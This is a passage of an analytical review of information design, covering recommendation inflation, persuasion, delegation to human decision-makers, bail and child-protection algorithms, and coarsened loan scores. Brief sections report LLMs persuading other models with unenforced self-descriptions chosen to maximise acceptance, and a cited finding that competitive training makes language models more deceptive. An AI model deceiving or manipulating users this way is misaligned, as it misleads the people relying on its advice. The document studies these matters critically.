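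In theory, a designer who faces this higher threshold calls one in six blue balls red, instead of one in two. Someone who actually needs 75% gains nothing from the extra honesty, because the designer again leaves her indifferent. But someone who needs only 50%, and can convince the designer that she will hold out for 75%, guesses correctly 89% of the time instead of 67%. Holding out is difficult because the designer could tempt her with a 67% chance of red. A bank could commit to the higher threshold by writing it into its lending policy.

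### Why a firm recommends poor matches

A firm can also profit from bad recommendations that its customers expect. In Peitz and Sobolev's model, *picky* customers like a product only if it suits them, and only the firm knows whether it does. *Flexible* customers like it equally well either way. Suppose a picky customer values the product at 110 if it suits her and 30 if it doesn't, with equal chances, and a flexible customer values it at 90. Each unit costs 75 to make, so selling one to a picky customer it doesn't suit destroys 45 of value. The firm sells online, where it can make personal recommendations, and in a shop, where it cannot. Shopping in person is less convenient, so the product is worth 10 less to any customer who buys it there.

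Suppose 300 of a firm's 1,000 customers are picky. If the firm recommends honestly and charges 90 online, it sells to the 700 flexible customers and 150 of the picky ones, and earns 15 on each sale, or 12,750 in total. Those 150 picky buyers would have paid 110. The firm can exploit this by also recommending the product to 50 of the 150 picky customers whom it does not suit. A picky customer who gets a recommendation knows she has a 75% chance of a good match, so she expects a value of 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 30 = 90, which equals the price. She still buys, and the firm's profit rises to 13,500, but a quarter of the picky buyers regret the purchase.

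The firm stops at 50 because more bad recommendations would force it to cut the price for everyone. It inflates its recommendations only because it charges different kinds of customers the same price. If all customers were picky, it would recommend only good matches and charge 110, because each bad sale would lower what buyers were willing to pay by more than it brought in.

An obvious remedy is to ban recommendations of bad matches. The table shows total value, which is what the product is worth to its buyers minus the cost of making it.

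| Picky customers per 1,000 | No rule | Honest recommendations required |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 13,500 | 15,750 |
| 540 | 12,300 | 11,750 |

With 300 picky customers, the ban works because the firm keeps its online price at 90 and the 50 bad sales disappear. With 540, the firm changes its prices because it earns 11,750 by charging 110 online and selling to flexible customers in the shop for 80, compared with 10,950 by recommending honestly at 90. The ban then prevents 90 bad sales, which would have destroyed 4,050 of value, but it sends 460 flexible customers to the less convenient shop, at a cost of 4,600.

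Whether this counts as a failure depends on whose welfare matters. Peitz and Sobolev show that the ban never makes consumers as a group worse off. In the first case, 150 picky buyers pay 90 for something worth 110. In the second, the firm takes all the gains with or without the ban. A regulator concerned only with consumers could therefore support the ban in both cases.

Peitz and Sobolev get similar results when a platform makes the recommendations and a separate seller sets the prices. The ban then backfires in more cases, because the platform must give up more of the profit to keep the seller from moving flexible customers to its own shop. A cap on the platform's share of the profits can make inflated recommendations more common. A regulator could achieve the best outcome by allowing informative recommendations only at a price it chose, but it would need to know a lot about costs and tastes.

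All of this assumes that customers know how often the firm recommends a bad match. If they believed every recommendation was honest, the firm could charge them 110 for something worth 90 on average. An audit that published the true rate would prevent this overcharging, but it would not stop the firm from recommending bad matches.

### Which groups gain

Disclosure rules also divide gains among the people a decision affects. In *The welfare impact of recommendation algorithms*, Doval and Smolin (2025) argue that when a society chooses an algorithm, it in effect chooses how well each group will do. They show how to work out every combination of group outcomes that some disclosure rule could produce.

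In one of their examples, workers belong to two groups of equal size, A and B, and half of each group has high ability. Employers pay each worker a wage equal to the probability that the worker has high ability, given what the algorithm reveals. Suppose the algorithm uses three labels. The first goes only to high-ability workers from A, who earn 1, and the second only to low-ability workers from B, who earn 0. The third goes to low-ability workers from A and high-ability workers from B. Half of these workers have high ability, so they all earn 1/2. Group A then earns 3/4 on average and group B earns 1/4, although the groups are equally able and every label is accurate about the people who get it.

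The average wage across both groups is 1/2 under any rule, so disclosure can only move money from one group to the other. If the algorithm can use data on ability but not on group membership, both groups earn 1/2 on average whatever it reveals. Withholding data on group membership from the algorithm therefore protects group B here.

Equal treatment can also waste gains. Doval and Smolin describe an online marketplace where half of the sellers offer high quality. A seller's profit is 0 if buyers think the chance of high quality is below 1/3, 1/2 if they put it between 1/3 and 2/3, and 1 if they put it at 2/3 or more. With no disclosure, every seller earns 1/2. If the marketplace instead recommends all the high-quality sellers and a random half of the others, buyers put the chance of high quality at 2/3 for a recommended seller. High-quality sellers then earn 1, and low-quality sellers still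 earn 1/2 on average. Neither group loses, but the two groups can have equal profits only if both earn 1/2, as with no disclosure.

### Persuasion by language models

A language model that talks to a user has no published table of error rates to make its messages credible. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to replace commitment with the model's description of itself. A model selling a car might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, it would lie with 80% probability and admit the truth with 20%. If half of such cars are good, a buyer who believes this should respond to "the car is good" by raising her probability that it is good from 50% to about 56%.

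He and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one with explicit calculations and one in everyday language, mostly on other language models. They measured how often the listener accepted the proposal. In 1,000 scenarios where the persuading model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was given the relevant probabilities and payoffs, the acceptance rate was 98% with calculations and 85% with everyday language, compared with 38% for ordinary rhetorical appeals and 21% for a simple conversational approach. In these tests, the listeners' instructions explained Bayesian persuasion. When the models had to work out the probabilities and payoffs, everyday language did best, at 98%, and the two ordinary approaches rose to 74% and 62%.

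Another test examined whether the listeners were following the reasoning. Listeners that knew the theory accepted 80% of proposals when the calculations were correct, 56% when they were wrong, and 75% when they were irrelevant to the decision. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the mere presence of mathematics. He et al. also asked 25 AI researchers to compare messages, and the researchers preferred the Bayesian ones 63% of the time. Some said that the calculations gave a sense of authority even when they had not fully checked them.

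These results show that the method gets listeners to agree, but not that it solves the commitment problem. Nothing holds the model's rate of lying to the stated rate, and He and colleagues choose the stated probabilities to maximise acceptance. A rational listener who knew this would treat the self-description as cheap talk. The success rate also counts accepting a bad offer the same as accepting a good one.

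### Competing advisers

A user who cannot trust any single adviser might still do well by consulting several with different biases. Collina and colleagues (2025) prove this under a condition that they call *market alignment*. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, when she takes action *a* in state *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the payoff of adviser *i*. The condition requires weights *w*ᵢ that are non-negative and sum to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every state

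|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

Some weighted average of the advisers' aims must come within ε of the user's own, apart from a constant. No single adviser's aims have to be close to the user's, and nobody has to know the weights.

Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each model's utility is the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two utilities is then the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes. Because the 0.1 is constant, the condition holds with ε = 0. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average bonus is 0.1 for either drug and 0 for no treatment, so the smallest possible ε is 0.05. But if each company gained 0.2 from a prescription of any drug, the companies would share the same bias. Averaging would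 not remove it, and adding more such companies would not help.

In the simplest version of their game, each adviser commits to a rule for conversation. The user knows the rules, talks to all the advisers, and then acts. Suppose a perfectly aligned adviser, one with exactly her aims, could lead her to the best action given everything she and the advisers know. Then in every Nash equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own rule, her expected payoff is within 2ε of what she would get with the aligned adviser.

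The proof uses the fact that any of the advisers could switch to the rule that the aligned adviser would use, which would give the user the good outcome. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each one's payoff is at least as high under the equilibrium outcome as under the good one, and so is the weighted average of their payoffs. Since that average is within ε of the user's payoff, the equilibrium outcome can be worse for her than the good one by at most 2ε.

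A second version needs no assumption about what an aligned adviser could teach the user. She evaluates all the advisers in advance and then deals only with the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. The 2ε guarantee again holds in every equilibrium. A hospital that tested several products and contracted with one would be in roughly this position if it could measure how well each product served its patients, so competition here still depends on audits.

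Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is plausible. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then created 100 imperfect imitators by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the imitators had about 52% less squared error than the best single imitator. In a similar test on human film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. However, these are average errors, and the theorem needs a limit on the error for every action and state. Rewording instructions also produces more haphazard differences than commercial interests would. In separate simulations of the game in which the user picks one adviser, her payoff was always at least as high as the theory guarantees.

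The model in the first paper has only one user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many users who want different things. If providers can tailor their models to each user, a weak form of market alignment is enough for every user to do about as well in equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model. If each provider must offer everyone the same policy, the same condition also allows equilibria in which users learn nothing useful from the models, and only a stronger condition rules these out. Personalisation makes auditing harder, though, because error rates measured across all users may be a poor guide to the version that any one of them sees.

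Competition cannot help a user who has only one adviser, the case studied in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026). Competition may also harm the user if advisers compete for something other than her welfare. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by El and Zou that training language models to win in competitive settings makes them more deceptive as well as more successful. In Collina and colleagues' game, an adviser cannot win the user over by deception because the user knows every adviser's rule and can work out how much it would benefit her, but a user who picks whichever chatbot sounds most convincing lacks this protection.

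## Decision-makers with their own knowledge and their own aims

A vendor that advises customers has to leave the decision to them. An organisation that gives software to its own staff can also act on the predictions itself in some cases and pass only the rest to staff. Staff may have information that the software lacks, so letting them decide can improve decisions, but they may also use that discretion to pursue aims that differ from the organisation's.

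Economists call the question of how much authority to hand over *delegation*, and have studied it since Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) compares delegation, in which a principal limits what an informed person may do, with persuasion, in which the principal limits what a person who is free to choose any action may learn. Loosening either limit lets the person make better use of information, but gives the principal less control over the decision if the person has different aims. The paper proves that certain versions of the two problems are equivalent. Xu studies a designer who can limit both actions and information.

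### The disagreement interval

In Xu's model, the designer first commits to a rule for turning data into a prediction, with a limit on how informative the prediction can be. Once the prediction appears, he either acts on it or hands the case to a decision-maker, who sees the prediction and also has a private signal. Each knows what the other wants and how reliable the private signal is.

Suppose the designer is a child protection agency that must decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. It counts a needless investigation as a loss of 0.4 and a missed case as a loss of 0.6, so it wants to investigate whenever the probability that a child is in danger is at least 0.4. Its caseworker finds investigations burdensome and investigates only when that probability is at least 0.6. Xu calls the range between the two thresholds the *disagreement interval*. If the agency and the caseworker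 had the same information, they would make different decisions only inside this range.

The caseworker also gets her own signal, perhaps from talking to the caller. It is right 80% of the time, whether or not the child is in danger.

Xu's Proposition 1 states when the agency gains by handing her a case. Her two possible signals must move her belief to opposite sides of the disagreement interval, below 0.4 after a reassuring signal and above 0.6 after a worrying one. After either signal, she then makes the decision the agency would have made if it had seen what she saw.

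The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. A signal that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by four if it is worrying and divides them by four if it is reassuring. The caseworker's threshold of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. A worrying signal raises her odds past it only if they were above 0.375 beforehand, a probability of 0.273. The agency's threshold of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 2/3. A reassuring signal lowers her odds below it only if they were under 8/3 beforehand, a probability of 0.727. Delegation therefore helps only when the prediction leaves her belief between 0.273 and 0.727.

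Below 0.273, the caseworker never investigates. The agency would not have investigated either, so it neither gains nor loses by delegating. Just above 0.727, delegation does harm because the agency would investigate even after a reassuring signal, whereas the caseworker would not do so until the prediction reached 0.857. Xu's Proposition 9 shows more generally that whenever the two thresholds differ and the person's signal never settles the matter completely, delegating is strictly worse than acting directly at some beliefs.

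A better-informed caseworker can be worse for the agency. Suppose the prediction is 0.8 and the agency has to let her decide. If her signal is right 60% of the time, a reassuring one lowers her belief only to 0.73, so she always investigates and the agency's expected loss is 0.080. If it is right 80% of the time, a reassuring signal lowers her belief to 0.5 and she drops the case against the agency's wishes, which raises the loss to 0.112. If it is right 90% of the time, her belief falls to 0.31, at which the agency would also drop the case, and the loss is 0.056. Xu proves that an agency free to keep the decision is never worse off when the caseworker knows more.

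### How a more accurate prediction can do harm

Suppose 35% of the reported children are in danger, and the best available prediction puts the probability of danger for each report at either 0.2 or 0.8. These probabilities must average 0.35 across all reports, so 250 out of 1,000 reports score 0.8. Of those 250, 200 concern a child in danger. The other 750 reports score 0.2, and 150 of them concern a child in danger.

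If the caseworker sees the full prediction and must decide every case, a worrying signal in a low-scoring case raises her belief that the child is in danger only to 0.5, so she investigates none of the 750 low-scoring cases and misses the 150 children in danger. In a high-scoring case, a reassuring signal lowers her belief to 0.5, so she investigates only if her signal is worrying. She misses 40 of the 200 children in danger and needlessly investigates 10 of the other 50. The total loss is 190 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 118, or 0.118 per report.

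If the algorithm decides alone, it investigates only the 250 high scorers. It misses 150 children and makes 50 needless investigations, for a loss of 150 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.4 = 110, or 0.110 per report.

If the caseworker decides without a prediction, she starts with a 0.35 probability that the child is in danger. A worrying signal raises it to 0.68 and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.12, so she always does what her signal suggests. In 1,000 reports, she misses a fifth of the 350 children in danger and needlessly investigates a fifth of the other 650. The loss is 70 × 0.6 + 130 × 0.4 = 94, or 0.094 per report.

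So the caseworker does better without the algorithm than with it, because a low score discourages her from acting on worrying signals that the agency would want her to act on. Automating the high scores and leaving her the low ones doesn't help, because she investigates none of the low ones and the loss stays at 0.110. This illustrates Xu's Proposition 10: if the aims differ and the person's signal is imperfect, providing no algorithm can be strictly better than providing the most informative one.

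The agency can reduce its loss further by making the low score less discouraging. Suppose the software takes about 103 of the 250 high-scoring reports at random and pools them, unmarked, with the 750 low-scoring ones. The agency investigates the remaining 147 itself, 29 of them needlessly. The pool now holds 853 reports, of which 233 concern a child in danger, so the caseworker's belief is 0.273. A worrying signal raises that belief to exactly 0.6, so she investigates. She misses a fifth of the 233, or 47 children, and needlessly investigates a fifth of the other 620, or 124. Including the agency's 29, there are 153 needless investigations, and the overall loss is about 0.089 per report.

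| Arrangement | Children missed per 1,000 reports | Needless investigations | Loss per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker decides every case with the full prediction | 190 | 10 | 0.118 |
| Algorithm alone | 150 | 50 | 0.110 |
| Caseworker alone | 70 | 130 | 0.094 |
| Blurred prediction with selective automation | 47 | 153 | 0.089 |
| Caseworker who shares the agency's aims, full prediction | 30 | 170 | 0.086 |

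The last row is a benchmark. With a full prediction, if the caseworker must decide every case, the agency loses 0.032 per report because its aims differ from the caseworker's. The blurred design recovers about nine-tenths of that loss.

Xu's Proposition 8 describes the best prediction in general. It uses a value curve, which here shows the designer's payoff at each belief if he delegates only when that is better for him. The curve jumps at a belief that Xu calls ρ, where the decision-maker would be exactly indifferent after a private signal that favours the designer's preferred action. If the designer is keener to act than she is, then

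ρ = (1 − *q*₀)*a* / [(1 − *q*₀)*a* + *q*₁(1 − *a*)],

where *a* is her threshold and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the chances that her signal is right for a safe child and for a child in danger. In the example this is 0.12/0.44, or 0.273.

To find the best prediction, the designer compares the points on the curve at ρ and at the two beliefs that the most informative prediction would produce. If a convex curve can pass through all three points, he should reveal everything. If not, the best prediction depends on the prior. When the prior is above ρ, he should keep the high score as strong as possible and weaken the low one so that it lowers the belief only to ρ. When the prior is below ρ, he should do the reverse, and when it equals ρ, he should reveal nothing. The agency's payoffs are −0.120 at a belief of 0.2, −0.091 at ρ = 0.273 and −0.080 at 0.8. A straight line between the outer two points has a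 value of −0.115 at 0.273. The middle point is above that line, so no convex curve fits and the agency should weaken the low score.

This design would be uncomfortable to run. About 83 of the 103 pooled reports concern a child in danger, and the caseworker misses 17 of these children, all of whom the agency would have found by acting on the original scores. In return, she finds 120 of the 150 low-scoring children in danger, all of whom the algorithm alone would have missed. The agency would also be tempted to look up the original scores and pull the 103 reports back out. If the caseworker found out, she would put the chance of danger in the remaining reports at 0.2 and stop investigating them, so the agency has to keep to its rule. It might also lack the legal power to investigate high-scoring reports automatically, since Xu reads the European Union's rules on human oversight as requiring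 a person to decide every high-risk case.

### Bail judges

The example assumes that the caseworker's own signal is useful. If it were no better than chance, the agency would never gain by handing her a case.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether bail judges in a large American city have information that an algorithm lacks. For each defendant, the judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they can override. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

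A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient or stricter than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked whether fewer of those people missed court or were arrested again than if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would do exactly as well as it did.

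Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that cases within a shift are assigned to judges largely by chance. Some judges release nearly everyone, so the researchers could compare strict and lenient judges to estimate how often defendants below any given score would offend or miss court if all of them were released.

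They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random (standard error 14 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

Xu suggests that differing aims may explain why people who work with an accurate algorithm often do worse than the algorithm would alone. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the judges Angelova and colleagues studied, because the comparison removes differences in leniency, and the result was much the same when each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society. A lack of private information doesn't explain it either, because a rational judge with nothing to add would follow the algorithm's ranking and match its performance. Most of these judges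 seem to have had information that they misread, whereas Xu's model assumes that people update their beliefs correctly.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and for similar defendants, so they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and the weaker judges on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences were not just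 luck.

These judges had little chance to learn about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. People who can gather more information may have more to add.

### Call screeners in Allegheny County

Child protection workers are one such group. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners hear the allegation and can look through a family's records. Since August 2016 they have also had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Xu writes that the highest-scoring reports go to investigation automatically, but Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that a supervisor can still decide not to investigate. The county therefore delegates these decisions too, but makes it harder to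 choose not to investigate.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a software fault to study whether the screeners noticed when scores were wrong. For a time, the tool misread some of its inputs and displayed scores that were too high or too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of reports to investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. Screeners were also less willing to follow a high-risk flag displayed by mistake, but they still sent 57% of those reports to investigation.

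So the screeners knew things the displayed score did not reflect. But they had access to the same county records that the tool should have read correctly, and those records may have been enough to reveal the error. This is good evidence that people can catch a faulty algorithm, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a working one.

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, tried to compare the screeners with a working tool. If the county had investigated every child with a high score, it would have investigated 68% of Black children and 50% of white children. The screeners, who saw the scores, sent 50% and 43% for investigation, which reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to 7. Some of this reduction may come from sending fewer children in both groups, and not from better judgement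 about individual families. The comparison of accuracy was inconclusive. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate by 4.5 percentage points, but after the county supplied corrected data, the screeners were more accurate by 2 points.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using almost 80,000 reports, mostly of neglect. Without the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send a report to investigation if it involved a Black child, and the tool reduced this gap by about 3 points. The share of reports that screeners dismissed but that led to a child entering foster care within six months also fell, by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of every other change in the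 county. Still, the two studies are compatible, because people and the algorithm may each reduce the disparities that the other would produce alone.

The strongest evidence that such workers add something comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere in the United States. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave teams of workers risk scores for a randomly chosen subset of families. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21% lower in the families whose scores the teams could see, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. They didn't simply investigate more of the high scorers. Notes from their discussions suggest that having the score let them concentrate on information it left out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

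The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate by two indirect methods that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the teams that had the score. This estimate is less certain than the finding that the teams did better with the score than without it.

These workers also had a different aim. The algorithm predicted whether a child would enter foster care, while the workers seem to have considered which children an investigation would help. Stapleton and colleagues similarly found that Allegheny's screeners did not accept the tool's targets as the measure of a good decision. In Xu's model, the agency's losses define what counts as a mistake. If an agency derives those losses from a target that omits something important, a caseworker who looks biased may be making better decisions than the agency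 would.

### When the designer does not know the person's aims

The agency's best rule in the example leaves the caseworker indifferent between investigating and not investigating after a worrying signal, so a small error about her threshold can make the rule fail. Suppose the agency believes she acts at 0.6, but she acts at 0.65. A worrying signal about a pooled report still raises her belief that the child is in danger only to 0.6, so she investigates none of the 853 and misses all 233 children in danger. The loss rises from 0.089 to 0.151, higher than under any other arrangement in the table.

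An error in the other direction adds very little loss. If she acts at 0.5, the blurred rule gives a loss of 0.089, compared with 0.086 under the best rule for that threshold. The agency should therefore assume that she is more reluctant than she seems. The simpler way to allow for this is to pool more high-scoring reports, since pooling fewer low-scoring ones would leave some low scores exposed. Pooling about 182 of the 250 high scorers raises the pool's average to 0.317, and a worrying signal then raises her estimate to 0.65. The loss is 0.092 whether her threshold is 0.6 or 0.65. This safer rule has the lower expected loss if the agency sees even a 5% chance that the true threshold is 0.65.

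In practice, there may be no single threshold to aim for. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior call screeners in Allegheny County consistently sent more reports to investigation than their junior colleagues. One person's threshold can also change over time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Misconduct changed little, so the judges seem to have been responding to public scrutiny and not to better information. A rule based on a judge's decisions in an election season would therefore use the wrong threshold for the rest of her term.

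It is also hard to infer a person's aims from her decisions, because they depend on her information too. Suppose a caseworker receives a worrying signal about a report that scores 0.2 and does nothing. She may be the reluctant caseworker of the example, whose belief has risen to 0.5 but who acts only at 0.6. Or she may share the agency's threshold of 0.4 but have a signal that is right only 70% of the time, so her belief has risen only to 0.37.

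The agency should treat the two caseworkers differently. Blurring the low score reduces the loss from 0.110 to 0.089 with the first caseworker but raises it to 0.128 with the second, because it encourages her to act on a weak signal. The agency could tell them apart by watching how they handle reports that score 0.8. After a reassuring signal, the reluctant caseworker drops the case, while the one who shares the agency's aims still investigates.

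## Coarser signals for people who misread probabilities

Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied seem to have misread the information they had. Such mistakes can lead to a bad decision even when the designer and the decision-maker want the same thing. When the decision-maker does not follow Bayes' rule, the designer can sometimes improve her decisions by telling her less.

### Too little or too much weight on advice

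Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, describe misreading with a formula from the economist David Grether. Written in odds, the formula is

posterior odds = prior odds × *L*(own evidence) × *L*(AI's score)^α.

Here *L* is the strength of a piece of evidence, or how many times as likely it is to appear for a good borrower as for a defaulter. A rational officer has α = 1. An officer with α below 1 gives the AI too little weight, which Dreyfuss and Hoong call *automation neglect*, and one with α above 1 gives it too much, which is *automation bias*.

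The loan officer's prior is 0.6, and her software gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The high score multiplies her odds by 6, and the low score divides them by 3.5. If α is 0.5, her beliefs are 0.79 and 0.44 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, so she is too unsure but still makes the right decisions. Once α falls below about 0.32, she approves the low scorers too, and her accuracy drops from 80% to the 60% she would get with no software. If α is 2, her beliefs are 0.98 and 0.11, and she still makes the right decisions when the score is her only new information. But if an interview turns up a fact that is ten times as likely for an applicant who will default as for one who will repay, she should refuse even an applicant who scored 0.9, and with α = 2 she would still approve.

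Neglect seems to be common. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged whether people in photographs were over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their estimates. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, while the AI's was 76.3%, so they gained less than a third of the improvement available from simply following it. The way they updated did not change during the experiment.

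### Why a vaguer message can help

Suppose a bank's software produces calibrated scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, all equally common. The bank considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so it wants its officer to approve at 0.6 and 0.8, which would make her right 70% of the time. But she is over-cautious and approves only if the average score of applicants with the message she sees is at least 0.7. If she sees the exact scores, she approves only at 0.8 and is right 65% of the time. If she sees only whether the score is above 0.5, the average score in the "above" group is exactly 0.7, so she approves at both 0.6 and 0.8 and is right 70% of the time.

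Grether's formula shows how an officer could behave this way. Suppose she reads a file and estimates a 0.4 chance of repayment. The software has already taken account of everything in the file, so she should go by the score alone. Instead, she counts her own estimate as well and gives the score half its proper weight. A score of 0.6 then raises her estimate only to 0.45, and a score of 0.8 raises it to 0.57. If she is told only that the score is above 0.5 and averages these two estimates, she arrives at 0.51 and approves the loan.

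The bank uses the same technique as the vendor who mixed low scorers into his "approve" group, but here it corrects a mistake instead of exploiting the officer's trust. The technique also depends on how cautious she is.

| What the officer sees | Approves at 0.5 | Approves at 0.7 | Approves at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 70% | 65% | 65% |
| Above or below 0.5 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Above or below 0.7 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
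| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An officer who reads scores correctly decides just as well when told only whether a score is above 0.5, because she has no useful information of her own. But an officer who needs 0.75 to approve someone finds "above 0.5" too weak and refuses everybody.

Dreyfuss and Hoong generalise this reasoning. They call the cases where a biased officer and a perfectly Bayesian one would act differently on the same information *disagreement regions*. In the example, this region is the score of 0.6. The designer can shrink such a region by pooling it with neighbouring scores where both officers would take the action he wants. The theory assumes only that stronger evidence never lowers the biased officer's belief and that her belief changes smoothly, so the designer does not need to know why she goes wrong.

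Their Proposition 1 confirms that the designer should reveal full scores if the officer reads them correctly. Proposition 2 covers a biased officer whose own information the designer knows. The designer then does best by splitting the scores at a single cutoff and sending one of two messages, which beats revealing the full score. Two messages are enough because the officer has only two actions. The result also assumes that a pooled message leaves her with some weighted average of the beliefs she would have had after the separate scores.

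How much the designer can correct depends on the direction of the decision-maker's mistake. Suppose she would refuse without the AI. If she overreacts to it, she approves at scores that are too low. A cut at the right score fixes this completely, because she already refuses with no message and "below" is worse news than no message. If she neglects the AI, "above" must be strong enough evidence to change her decision. When the neglect is severe, the designer has to raise the cut above its ideal place, so that she refuses some good applicants but is persuaded to approve the rest.

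### Where to put the cut

A bank rarely knows what its officer thinks of each file before she sees the score. Under Proposition 3 in Dreyfuss and Hoong, the bank should then set the cut at about the score where the AI would switch from refusing to approving if it decided alone. That score is 0.5 when the two mistakes are equally costly.

For any cut, officers with a very poor impression of an applicant refuse and those with a very good impression approve, whatever the message, while those in between follow the message. Raising the cut slightly gives a "no" to applicants just below the new cut, which changes the decision only if the officer follows the message. It also makes both messages more favourable to the applicant, since "yes" stands for higher scores and "no" includes some better ones, so the range of impressions at which officers follow the message shifts.

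If the second effect is small, the designer can concentrate on the applicants at the cut. He should place the cut where approving and refusing them are equally good, given what the officers who follow the message know. If those officers' impressions are typical of all officers, this is exactly where the AI alone would switch between refusing and approving. The approximation gets worse as either condition fails. In the table, the officer who needs 0.75 ignores a cut at 0.5 but would follow one at 0.7, so the second effect is large and the rule works badly.

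Proposition 3 compares cuts only with one another. It does not prove that the best cut beats the full score when the designer doesn't know the officer's information, because a single cut may improve decisions on some files and worsen them on others. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore leave this question to an experiment.

### The loan-specialist experiment

Lenders already use coarse messages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy many American mortgages, supply software that returns categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether it matters where the cutoff between categories is set.

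In October and November 2024 they recruited 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors, of whom 149 completed the study. Participants had 12 years of experience on average. Each judged real applications from the lender Home Credit, whose records showed whether the borrower had repaid on time, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Participants made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. They saw no AI output in one condition, a score from 0 to 100 in another, and in the other three only whether the score was above 30, 50 or 70. They also received information about how the AI worked and how accurate it was.

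| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 68% |
| The score | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time. With the cut at 50, which the theory recommends, specialists were right 4 percentage points more often than with the raw score and 6 points more often than with no AI. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences in the applications, the advantage over the raw score shrank to about 3 points but remained statistically significant. The other two cuts did no better than the raw score, so a simpler message alone does not explain the benefit. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the cut at 50 than with the score, or roughly three seconds per application.

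The pattern of decisions fits the theory. Specialists who saw the score gave too much weight to their own impressions. With the cut at 50, specialists generally followed the message if they had put the chance of repayment between about 40% and 90% after reading the application, and otherwise relied on their own judgment. Most of the gain came from approving good borrowers they would otherwise have refused. Specialists consistently approved loans when they put the chance of repayment above 50%, so their mistakes came mainly from how they estimated that chance.

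Compared with no AI, the message with a cutoff at 50 raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although the two groups did about equally well without AI. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists what they would like to use, 69 chose the full score, 45 a yes-or-no message and 35 no AI. Many would have set the cutoff above 50. A bank that let its staff choose their own display would therefore often get a worse one than the theory recommends.

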